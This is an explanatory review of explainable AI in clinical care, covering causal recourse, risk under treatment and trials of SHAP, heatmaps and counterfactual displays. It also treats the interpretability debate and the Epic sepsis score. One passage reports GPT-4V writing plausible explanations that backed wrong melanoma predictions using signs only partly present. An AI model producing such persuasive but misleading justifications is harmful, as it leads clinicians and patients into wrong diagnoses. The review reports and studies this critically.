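In the radiotherapy example, changing the covariate would change the patient's outcome. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive six months, but only 20% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that if a model is calibrated both before and after it changes who gets a treatment, the treatment made no difference to the outcome for anyone whose care changed.

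A loss of calibration shows that the model changed outcomes, but not whether it improved or worsened them. For example, a model that led doctors to save half of the patients it flagged would be badly calibrated afterwards.

They conclude that a model that is well calibrated before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. I think this goes too far, because the theorem is about a single outcome. If the centre had withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients with slow-growing tumours, survival and calibration would have stayed the same, and those patients would have avoided the side effects. The original pneumonia project similarly aimed to treat people at home if they would do just as well there.

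### Recourse through a causal model

One remedy is to work out how an action would change all the covariates before running the model. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, illustrate this with a bank that lends to anyone whose salary plus five times their savings is at least $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings. Under an ordinary counterfactual explanation, the applicant would need a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a raise of $10,000 would be enough to get the loan, because it would also add $3,000 to savings.

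Their method needs a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each covariate in terms of its causes. The do-operator replaces the equation for each covariate we act on with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

For Patient B, we can use the version of the pneumonia model that includes creatinine. Patient B's creatinine is 3, and the predicted risk is still 18.2%. Suppose these equations are true:

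BUN = 20 + 8 × litres of fluid missing + u₁

creatinine = 1 + 0.4 × litres of fluid missing + u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ stand for everything else that affects this patient's values. If Patient B is 3 litres short of fluid, the calculation goes like this:

1. Find what is particular to the patient. A BUN of 60 means that u₁ is 16, and a creatinine of 3 means that u₂ is 0.8.
2. Carry out the action by setting the missing fluid to 0.
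3. Recalculate the rest. BUN falls to 36 and creatinine to 1.8, and the predicted risk is 9.8%.

One action changes both covariates, and the hospital would now send Patient B home. A search that changed only BUN would have found no way to reach that decision, because even a BUN of 0 gives a risk of 10.9% if creatinine stays at 3.

Karimi and colleagues distinguish covariates that we can act on from those that change only when something else does, such as a credit score. BUN is similar, since a doctor can't set it directly. Some actions add to what the body is doing without replacing it. For example, giving insulin to someone with diabetes doesn't switch off the body's own regulation of insulin.

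They tested the method on German credit data. For 50 people whom the model had classed as risky, ordinary counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort than their method with one type of model and 65% more with another. They measured effort as the size of the changes people had to make, and the comparison depends on their causal equations being right.

The method's main weakness is that it assumes we know every equation and that there are no hidden confounders. According to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), later work proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, although a method given only which covariates cause which can find actions that will probably work. Few hospitals could specify even those causal links for 46 covariates.

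A more basic problem with using the method in medicine is that it looks for actions that change the prediction. This suits a loan applicant, because the prediction decides whether they get the loan, but a patient wants to survive. The pneumonia records used a BUN of 0 when nobody had measured it. If the hospital did the same with the original invented model, the easiest way to get Patient B sent home would be to cancel the blood test, which would lower the predicted risk to 3.6%. Even a perfect causal model of the covariates would allow this, so we would also need a causal model of death to rule it out.

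### Risk under a stated treatment

Another remedy is to build a model that predicts what would happen under each treatment. For people with asthma, it would show a 5% risk in intensive care and a 20% risk at home, so the 5% would not be taken as a reason to send them home. *Prediction Under Interventions* defines these risks for treatment strategies over time, such as "never treated" and "always treated", and develops ways to check the predictions, using donor liver allocation as an example.

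Estimating these risks from hospital records requires several assumptions. "Treated" must mean roughly the same thing for every patient, which is a problem for "lower the BUN" because fluids and diet can both lower it but are different treatments. Some patients of every kind must have received each treatment. The records must include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Khademi and Honavar, who use similar assumptions to study a model's output, point out that no amount of observational data can test the last one.

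We can't learn from the invented asthma records that the risk at home is 20%, because they include nobody with asthma who went home. Adding a few such patients might make the records more misleading. If doctors had sent home only the 100 mildest cases and 3 had died, a careless analyst would conclude that home was safer than intensive care. A randomised trial would avoid this problem, but sending people with asthma home would be unethical if doctors already believe it could kill them.

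*Making predictions under interventions* argues that it is widespread practice to enter the values expected after treatment into an ordinary predictive model, and that this shouldn't be expected to give accurate answers. A GP who typed a lower cholesterol into QRISK, which British doctors use to decide whether to offer statins, would be making the same mistake as someone who reads Patient B's 9.8% as a promise.

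It is safer to take the effect of a treatment from trials and use the model only for the starting risk. If a patient's risk of a heart attack is 12% without a drug, and trials show that the drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks in people like them, the risk with the drug is about 9%. This works even if the model doesn't capture what causes heart attacks. But the 12% must be the risk without the drug, and if many patients in the records were already taking the drug, the model's estimate will be too low.

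### Showing the treatments behind a score

*Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions* (Loreaux, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2022) takes a less ambitious approach, leaving the predicted risk unchanged and showing the doctor which treatments the patient will probably get. The team trained a neural network on 18,335 stays in intensive care at a Boston hospital. Using data from the first 24 hours of a stay, it predicts whether the patient will die there and whether they will receive each of 13 treatments, such as antibiotics, a transfusion or a ventilator.

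Two men in their early eighties had just had heart bypass surgery, and both had a low predicted risk of death. For one, the network predicted mainly drugs to remove excess fluid. For the other, it predicted a much higher chance of a transfusion, extra fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure, and his stay was indeed more complicated. A doctor who saw only the two low risks might have thought that both men needed little care.

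For the patients with asthma, a display like this would show "5% risk of death, almost certain to need intensive care", which would probably stop most doctors from sending them home. The display requires no causal assumptions, because it only predicts what usually happens.

For the same reason, it can't estimate what the risk would be without the treatments. Loreaux and colleagues describe the low risks as depending on the expected care, but their network predicts deaths and treatments side by side and doesn't test whether the treatments keep the risk low. The warning also works only for listed treatments that the network predicts well. The network's AUC was 0.90 for antibiotics but only 0.63 for ventilation, one of the treatments a doctor would most want to know about. Loreaux and colleagues hadn't yet tried the display with clinicians.

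### What a non-causal explanation is good for

Ordinary explanations are still useful. Chukwu and colleagues note that a method that works well for debugging a system may mislead people when used as advice, and vice versa. "The model would admit Patient A without asthma" is terrible advice, but it exposes the asthma problem without anyone having to estimate a causal effect.

Using explanations to find errors in a patient's data doesn't require causal assumptions either. Suppose the laboratory mixed up two samples and a repeat test shows that Patient B's BUN was 36 all along. Then 9.8% is the right prediction to use, because correcting the record changes only what the doctor knows about the patient.

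If Patient B's BUN really had been 60 on arrival and had fallen to 36 after a night of fluids, the model would again predict 9.8%. But that prediction is based on patients who arrived with a BUN of 36, and Patient B may still be sicker than they were.

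## Do clinicians decide better when they see explanations?

Suppose a doctor is about to send Patient A home when she sees that the model subtracted 0.8 for asthma. She might realise that the prediction is unsafe and admit the patient. Or she might skim the explanation, be persuaded by its detail and follow the model more readily than before. Only an experiment can show which happens more often.

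### What a trial has to compare

If doctors decide better with a prediction and an explanation than with neither, the prediction may account for all of the improvement. A trial therefore needs three conditions: no model, the prediction alone, and the prediction with its explanation. The effect of the explanation is the difference in doctors' performance between the last two.

The trial also needs cases that the model gets wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, to keep the study reasonably short, and acknowledges that agreeing with incorrect advice has different implications. When all the advice is correct, even a bad explanation improves accuracy if it persuades people to follow the advice.

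If a trial includes both kinds of case, we can split its overall result into two parts:

change in accuracy = a × G − (1 − a) × L

Here a is the share of cases the model gets right, G is how much people's accuracy rises on those cases, and L is how much it falls on the others. A display that only makes people follow the model more often increases both G and L. Whether this raises or lowers average accuracy depends on a, which the researchers often choose when they pick the cases.

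A questionnaire about trust is easier to run than a test of decisions, but it measures something else. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, define trust as an attitude and reliance as the influence that a model has on someone's behaviour. They measure reliance with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

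A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the model, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its estimate. Suppose she puts Patient A's risk of dying at home at 15%, sees the model's 5.2% and settles on 10.1%. Her weight of advice is 0.5, and she still admits the patient. A more persuasive screen might raise the weight to 1, and she would then send the patient home. If the true risk at home is 20%, as in the invented example of 1,000 people with asthma, the more persuasive screen led to the worse decision.

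Nicolson and colleagues call this over-reliance, which means relying on the model when its estimate is worse than the doctor's own. Under-reliance means not using the model when its estimate is better. A doctor's reliance is appropriate if she avoids both mistakes.

Favourable ratings don't show that reliance is appropriate. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians gave SHAP explanations average ratings between 3.60 and 4.60 on seven questions, but the researchers warn against taking this as evidence of clinical benefit. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* reports ten clinicians' opinions of three ways to explain a prediction of whether a Covid-19 patient needed a hospital bed. Such preferences can help a designer choose how to display explanations. But in a prescribing study by Nagendran and colleagues, cited by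 Nicolson and colleagues, doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how much it influenced them.

### Trials that explained the covariates

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) studied 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery, as they worked through short case descriptions. They made each decision before and after seeing a model's advice. The advice came alone, with SHAP, or with SHAP and a clinical explanation.

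Doctors followed the advice more when it came with SHAP, and most when it also came with the clinical explanation. Among senior doctors, the average weight of advice was 0.34 for the advice alone, 0.57 with SHAP and 0.73 with both. For residents, who are still training, it was 0.51, 0.59 and 0.73. Doctors who trusted the system more, or found it more satisfying and usable, tended to accept more of its advice.

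The study measured how much the doctors accepted the advice, so its results can't show whether their decisions got better. A weight of 0.73 is an improvement on 0.34 if the advice was usually good, but otherwise the extra explanation did harm.

The clinical explanation may also have been persuasive partly because it was in words. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a method that measures how the prediction changes when one covariate is removed. Members of the public and medical students said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more than SHAP. But once the researchers took format into account, only the text version of Occlusion-1 beat the SHAP chart, so people seem to have responded mainly to the text format.

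He, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of decisions in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, first unaided, then with the model's recommended dose, and then with the dose and an explanation. The explanation used a method related to SHAP that also assigns part of the prediction to pairs of covariates, such as a glucose reading combined with an earlier dose. Three specialists set the reference doses.

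The clinicians' average error was 1.14 units unaided, 1.01 with the recommended dose, and 0.89 with both the dose and an explanation. The total improvement was statistically significant, but neither the improvement from adding the dose nor the further improvement from adding the explanation was significant alone. The four junior clinicians, with one to three years of experience, improved significantly, while the four senior ones hardly changed. All eight saw the same patients under the three conditions in the same order, with at least a week between conditions, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

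Clinicians' confidence rose from 7.2 out of 10 unaided to 7.8 with the dose and 8.5 with the explanation. The explanation clearly made them more confident, but its effect on their accuracy could have been due to chance.

In ten cases, He and colleagues made the explanation faulty by shuffling which contribution went with which covariate. Experts checked that the shuffled explanations made no medical sense, and nobody told the clinicians. The benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for the junior clinicians. However, the benefit score combines accuracy with confidence, so a clinician who noticed the nonsense and sensibly became less confident might also have lowered the score.

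The study's good explanations have a different problem. He and colleagues added constraints to the calculation until a panel of experts agreed that the explanations fitted medical knowledge, but the constraints changed only the explanations, not the model that recommends the dose. In one case, the original explanation showed a combination of glucose and insulin lowering the recommended dose, and the constrained explanation showed it raising the dose. If the pneumonia hospital added a constraint that asthma must never lower the risk, the doctor would no longer see the −0.8 that warned her.

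### SHAP or a transparent score

Gomez, Breininger and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals*, compared a post hoc explanation with an interpretable model. Glaucoma is an eye disease that can destroy sight without early symptoms. They asked 87 optometrists whether patients should see a specialist within three months, in three to 12 months, or not for now. An answer counted as correct if it matched whether and when the patient later had surgery.

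Each optometrist judged 20 patients, five in each condition. The unaided condition always came first, and the other three came in random order:

| | Correct referrals | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51% | – |
| Recommendation alone | 58% | 77% |
| Recommendation with SHAP | 60% | 92% |
| Recommendation with a transparent score | 62% | 85% |

The optometrists performed better with each of the three kinds of AI support than unaided, but the differences between the three were small enough that they could have been due to chance. With SHAP, the optometrists followed wrong advice significantly more often than with the recommendation alone. They rated their trust about the same in all three conditions, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed this difference.

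Each condition included only one wrong recommendation per optometrist, so Gomez and colleagues advise caution. The overall agreement rates are another reason for caution, because they imply that the optometrists followed *correct* advice only 71% to 78% of the time, less often than they followed wrong advice. For the wrong recommendations, the researchers had chosen cases that both of their models got wrong, so the measurements probably led optometrists to the same wrong answer. Some of the 92% might have chosen it without AI. This doesn't explain the rise from 77%, though, because the cases were allocated to the conditions at random.

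The SHAP display was also minimal. It listed the three most important covariates, such as "Low MD" (a poor result on a visual field test), without showing how much each contributed. An optometrist couldn't have used it to work out what would change the recommendation.

The transparent score did show this. In the example screen, a patient starts with 470 points and loses 9, 55, 19, 28 and 17 for five risk factors, leaving 342. Any score below 395 means an urgent referral. Without the 55-point deduction, the patient would have 397 points and fall in the less urgent band. Of the optometrists, 54% preferred this display and only 2% preferred a recommendation without an explanation. They exaggerated the urgency of 38% of cases with the score, compared with 49% when working unaided.

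On a separate set of patients, the score was less accurate overall than the neural network (71% against 77%), but it identified 69% of the patients who needed surgery within three months, compared with 35% for the network. If missing an urgent patient is the worse mistake, the interpretable score may be the better choice.

### What-if and counterfactual displays

Trials of what-if displays have mostly measured trust and reliance, often among people who aren't clinicians.

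*User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System* (2022) describes a display with sliders that let users change the probability of each of 13 anomalies that might explain a diagnosis. The researchers measured trust by a questionnaire and by how closely users' answers agreed with the model's. A user who moved a slider, spotted a mistake and rejected the diagnosis would count as trusting the model less.

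*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared point counterfactuals, which give one value (such as "the hospital would admit Patient A at a BUN of 64"), with interval counterfactuals, which give a range (such as "at any BUN of 64 or more"). Only the intervals made people rely on the AI significantly more than they did with no explanation, and this effect disappeared when the researchers hid important covariates. Some earlier studies found that counterfactuals affected trust, and others did not.

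An interval is easier to use than a point because it also shows the doctor what happens to the prediction at 70 or 80. But greater reliance on the model helps only if the model is right, so this experiment, like the one with 63 physicians and surgeons, leaves doubt about whether that reliance improved decisions.

Counterfactuals can also be images, altered so that the model would judge them differently. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment that randomly assigned 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation. One group saw counterfactual images. The others saw explanations from LIME or from LRP, which traces a prediction back through a neural network to the parts of the image that contributed to it. People who saw the counterfactuals reported better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction. None of the participants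 were experts, and the review mentions no effect on the accuracy of their decisions.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested "counter-explanations", which are reasons against the model's answer. They appeared only when a user's trust was above 8 out of 10, and they reduced over-reliance and made decisions more accurate in almost all the settings tested. For Patient A, a doctor inclined to accept "send home" might see that age 70 and a BUN of 40 both point towards admission. This is promising because it targets the people most likely to follow a wrong prediction, but a hospital would need to test it on clinicians and find a way to measure their trust during a busy shift.

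None of this tells us whether a clinician who can change Patient A's covariates is more likely to notice that the model is wrong.

### Heatmaps on X-rays and scans

The largest trials used images and tested a different kind of explanation, the heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that influenced the prediction. A heatmap does not show what the model detected there or how a different value would change the prediction.

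In a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice a biased model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Half saw only the models' predictions, and the rest also saw heatmaps. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

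| | Change in accuracy, prediction alone | Change in accuracy, prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians' unaided accuracy was 73%. Biased models lowered it by 11 percentage points. Heatmaps recovered about 2 of those points, which could be due to chance.

The heatmaps for the model biased by age hinted at the bias by highlighting bones, whose density reflects age, and other areas outside the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Jabbour attributes this to the need to understand both the heatmap and what it means. A clinician would have to notice that the bones were coloured, work out that the model was relying on age, and decide that age was a bad reason for its prediction.

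A list of covariates would have made the second step easier by showing "age 80". It might not have helped with the third, because older people do get pneumonia more often, and a doctor could easily accept age as a reason. A doctor would find it much harder to accept asthma as a reason for lower risk. These results give reason not to assume that a clue on the screen is enough, though they don't show that doctors would miss the −0.8.

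The review of imaging studies also describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI and 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding heatmaps raised this to 88.5%, but the further gain wasn't statistically significant.

### How much clinicians differ

Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and a doctor training in obstetrics to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, three times. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with a model's predictions, and 14.3 days when they also saw similar images from earlier pregnancies, with heatmaps marking the matching parts. The further improvement from these explanations could have been due to chance. The averages may also hide large differences between participants.

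Some of the ten did better with the explanations and some did worse. One participant agreed with 49% of the predictions without explanations and 98% with them. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. Participants who called the explanations helpful tended to improve, which suggests that people could tell whether the explanations helped them. This is the opposite of the finding about prescribing that Nicolson and colleagues cite, and it comes from only ten people.

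The explanations slightly increased the participants' confidence but not their trust. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some participants trusted the model less because its explanations didn't match how they judged age by eye. By the end of the study, the participants were less comfortable with the idea of using machine learning for this task in their own practice.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer benefit in a larger group. In the study, 76 dermatologists judged whether 16 skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The explanations described the visual signs that dermatologists look for and marked them on the image. Accuracy averaged 79.9% with the prediction alone and 82.7% with the explanation, a statistically significant rise. It improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and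 stayed the same for 22.

Each dermatologist assessed 16 images, so a rise of 2.8 percentage points means that each got less than half an image more right on average. They had already seen the same images with the prediction alone. Chanda and colleagues think memory is unlikely to have mattered much, since studies in radiology suggest that doctors rarely recognise images they have seen before. But no group looked at the images a second time without explanations, so the second look might account for some of the gain.

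An earlier study by some of the same researchers found only a small, non-significant improvement. It showed every explanation the model produced, including low-confidence ones, while the newer study showed only the one with the highest confidence. The newer study also used a more accurate model and gave the dermatologists less to do, so we can't attribute the difference in results to the shorter explanation alone.

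### When the explanation is a paragraph

Written explanations are the easiest kind to read and perhaps the easiest to believe. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested explanations written by GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images, in one experiment with the public and another with doctors. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that Nature Medicine published the work in August 2026.

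In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The table shows how much each display changed their accuracy, in percentage points:

| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
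| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The display that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Putting the last row into the earlier formula, with a equal to 10/12, gives 0.83 × 13.4 − 0.17 × 21.1, a gain of about 7.7 points. If the AI had been right only 60% of the time and people had reacted the same way, the written explanations would have lowered their accuracy by 0.4 points. The overall gain therefore came from the model's accuracy, not from people judging its answers better.

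GPT-4V wrote each explanation to support the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong. When the AI called one harmless but irregular mole a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half did not match the other, which is a real warning sign of melanoma. Xu and colleagues say that the explanations rarely invented signs but often relied on ones that were only partly present or hard to see. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that people without training found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

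In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the skin condition in each photograph instead of choosing between two options. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that accuracy rose by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with written explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. With written explanations, though, the doctors' confidence was a better guide to whether they were right.

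Xu and colleagues conclude that experienced physicians resisted the AI's errors, but the physicians' low starting accuracy makes it hard to tell how much they resisted. A doctor who would have given the wrong answer anyway can't become less accurate by following a wrong prediction. If the cases were equally hard, wrong advice could have lowered the physicians' accuracy by at most 11.5 points on average, while the public started at about 70% and could lose far more. Xu and colleagues say that the two experiments aren't directly comparable, and they recruited 320 medical students to do the physicians' task for a fairer comparison.

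In both groups, some participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's first. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its diagnosis first did worse in each group. Whatever kind of explanation a hospital uses, it could apply this finding by asking doctors to record their own judgement before the prediction appears.

### Why the results conflict

The table separates what the prediction added from what the explanation added in the trials that allow this comparison:

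| Trial | Effect of the prediction | Further effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin dose (He and colleagues) | error 0.13 units smaller | error 0.12 units smaller |
| Glaucoma referral (Gomez and colleagues) | +7 points | +2 points with SHAP, +4 with the score |
| Respiratory failure, standard model (Jabbour and colleagues) | +2.9 points | +1.5 points |
| Brain scans (35 neurosurgeons) | +5.2 points | +0.8 points |
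| Age of a fetus (Nicolson and colleagues) | error 7.8 days smaller | error 1.4 days smaller |
| Skin conditions, physicians (Xu and colleagues) | +25.8 points | −8.1 points with a written explanation |

The results conflict less than the headlines make it seem. Most of the improvement usually came from the prediction. Most explanations added a little more, but none of the additions in the table is clearly more than chance. Even these small gains may be overestimates, because in the studies of insulin, brain scans and fetal age, clinicians always saw the explanation last, when they had had the most practice.

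The results vary partly because the tasks differ. In the fetal-age study, the model's average error was 9.4 days, lower than the clinicians' error even with all the help available. In the glaucoma study, the AI was right 80% of the time, and the optometrists with the most support were right 62% of the time. People in both studies would have done better on average by copying the model, so an explanation could improve their results just by making them follow it more often. Such an explanation would be dangerous on a ward where the doctor often has information that the model lacks.

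Expertise matters too, but years of experience are a poor measure of it. Junior clinicians gained most in the insulin study, while experience made no difference to how much dermatologists or sonographers benefited. Nicolson and colleagues also cite a study of X-rays by Gaube and colleagues, in which explanations helped non-experts at the task but didn't significantly help experts. The effect probably depends on whether the person can check the explanation against something else. Junior doctors can learn from a good explanation but have less knowledge with which to reject a bad one, which would explain why good explanations helped them in the insulin study and faulty ones hurt them.

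The kind of error also matters, because an explanation can expose a mistake only if the mistake shows up in it, as the −0.8 for asthma does. Suppose Patient A also has a collapsed lung, which the invented model doesn't take as a covariate. The explanation would still list only age, BUN and asthma, so the doctor couldn't tell from it that the prediction was too low. In a study of antidepressants that Nicolson and colleagues cite, explanations of incorrect predictions made doctors' treatment choices worse.

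Finally, the trials measured different outcomes. The same explanation could raise acceptance and confidence, leave trust unchanged, and barely affect accuracy, so a researcher who measured only one of these could report success or failure depending on which one it was.

None of these trials measured what happened to patients. The participants judged case descriptions, past records or stored images, and their decisions had no effect on anyone's care. Doctors at a Shanghai hospital have been able to use He and colleagues' insulin system since December 2022, but the comparison of explanations used records from 40 patients, so it didn't measure whether anyone's blood sugar was better controlled.

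The trials also defined a correct decision differently. The melanoma study used biopsy results, and the insulin study used the opinion of three specialists. The glaucoma study used whether a surgeon had operated, which depends on the surgeon's habits as well as the condition of the patient's eye. An optometrist's urgent referral would count as wrong if early treatment by a specialist had made surgery unnecessary, even though the referral might have saved the patient's sight.

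## Must clinicians understand a model that has been shown to work?

Suppose a hospital runs a proper trial of a model whose workings nobody understands, and fewer patients die when doctors use it. It would be hard to defend replacing it with a worse model because the worse one was easier to understand. Several philosophers, doctors and lawyers therefore argue that proof of performance is what matters, and that demanding explanations can harm patients.

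### Aspirin, lithium and black boxes

The philosopher Alex John London made one of the best-known cases for this view in 2019. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) replies to him and quotes his main examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and after half a century of using lithium, they are still uncertain how it steadies mood.

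London adds that medical theories have a poor record. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more breast tissue made cancer less likely to return, until trials proved them wrong. Researchers hoped that beta-carotene and retinol would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped a trial early because those who took them had more cancer and more deaths. A model's agreement with medical theory is therefore weak evidence that it is safe. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" when there is no assurance that patients gain something to offset the lost accuracy.

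The history supports him on treatments. But a theory too weak to show that something works may still be reason enough to test it further. For example, a doctor can be suspicious of a model that treats asthma as protective without having a complete account of the disease.

London himself discusses the asthma case. He says the model was right about the risk of death under the hospitals' usual care, and might have helped find patients who needed more than that. The mistake would have been to use it for a decision that nobody had validated it for. He proposes approving each model for stated uses, as regulators do with drugs. Developers would test the model on data from several settings and compare it with standard care in trials that measure patients' outcomes, and hospitals would keep checking it afterwards.

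He is right about the mistake, but a trial would have revealed it only through deaths at home, whereas the readable rule revealed it beforehand. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, make the general point that developers can use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial. (Cinà worked part-time for Pacmed, a medical AI company, during the research.)

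Cinà and colleagues also reject the comparison with drugs. They point out that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because someone has to control the ways the machines can fail. A model is like such a machine in that it depends on local conditions. Aspirin has the same chemistry in every hospital, but a model's covariates change when a laboratory adopts a new test. Still, a radiographer can learn much of what she needs to know about the machine's failures from tests of its performance.

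### Would a more accurate model help more patients?

Hatherley and colleagues argue that accuracy doesn't guarantee better care, because a prediction helps a patient only if a clinician responds to it well. They cite research on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. This aversion is more common when the algorithm seems opaque.

A less accurate model can lead to better decisions if doctors follow it more often. Suppose doctors are right 70% of the time on their own, a readable model is right 80% of the time and a black box 85%. If doctors follow the readable model in nine cases out of ten but the black box in only five, regardless of whether the model is right, they will be right 79% of the time with the readable model and 77.5% with the black box.

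But the result depends on how often doctors follow each model, which can change. If a good trial persuaded them to follow the black box nine times out of ten, they would be right 83.5% of the time. Doctors' preference for readable models may be strongest when a model is new, as Rahman concluded about explanations.

Patients may also agree with London. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries, whose members were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. Hatherley and colleagues object to always putting accuracy first, but they don't want to ban black-box models. They also cite Rudin's argument that hospitals often don't have to choose between accuracy and interpretability.

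### Explanations that create false understanding

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) criticise post hoc explanations, but not models that people can read directly. They argue that post hoc explanations may not reflect how the model produced its prediction, and leave users with "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the model works.

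Their argument has several parts, which don't all hold up equally well:

- **The explanation only approximates the model.** This is true of LIME. It is less true of exact SHAP values, which add up to the model's own prediction, although a doctor can still misread them as answers to what-if questions.
- **A tiny change in the input can produce a very different explanation.** Doctors would have good reason to distrust a method that did this, although how often it happens depends on the method and the model.
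- **People turn explanations into convincing stories.** Some of the trials support this. The optometrists in Gomez and colleagues' study followed wrong advice more often when it came with SHAP.
- **A legal requirement to explain would exclude the best models.** This would happen only if regulators demanded a simple and accurate approximation of the whole model. A program can answer a what-if question about any model by running it again.

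Babic and colleagues recommend what-if questions, which let people ask for a model's output with different inputs. Their example is a doctor and prospective parents using a decision aid together when a baby may be born too early to survive. They think this builds trust better than giving reasons does. So these critics of explanation accept much of the claim that clinicians should be able to see what would change a prediction.

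They also make an exception for rationing. If a hospital uses a model's estimates of kidney damage to decide who gets a scarce dialysis machine, they would prefer a readable model even if it were less accurate, because people should know in advance how the hospital will choose. The same reasoning would apply to the invented pneumonia model whenever the hospital was short of beds.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that explanations can help people study a model in general but not judge a single prediction. According to Cinà and colleagues, the three argued this because users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for the case in front of them, and fall back on intuition. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, for example, the doctor doesn't know whether the model recognised a kidney or reacted to something else in the same place.

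Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to images. In a patient's records, a covariate such as glucose has a clear meaning, so a doctor can consider whether it is a sensible reason for the prediction. This is a fair point, but even a doctor who knows what BUN is can't tell whether a prediction is correct just from knowing that BUN raised it.

A single explanation is more useful for casting doubt on a prediction than for confirming it. If the doctor sees that asthma lowered Patient A's predicted risk, she has a reason to stop and check. But even when all the reasons look sensible, the model may have left out something important or given a covariate the wrong weight.

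### A sepsis score in new hospitals

People who argue that validation is enough assume that it has been done properly. A model can perform well on patients from the hospital where it was built and badly elsewhere, so researchers also need to test it on patients from other places or times, which is called external validation. The sepsis score in Epic's records system, which all six clinicians in Zhang and colleagues' study ignored, shows how much external validation can matter.

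Epic released the score in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the score on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites research on inpatients in which the score, at standard alert thresholds, caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. At those rates, in 1,000 stays with 70 cases of sepsis, the score would catch 23 cases and raise about 170 false alarms.

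Part of the gap arose because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but relied on billing codes that he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A hospital that read only "validated for sepsis" would not have known how sepsis was defined.

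*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs elsewhere ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. The score did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

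Both sides of the debate can cite this case. The first version of the score was a logistic regression, and it performed badly despite its simple structure. Researchers discovered this by testing the score.

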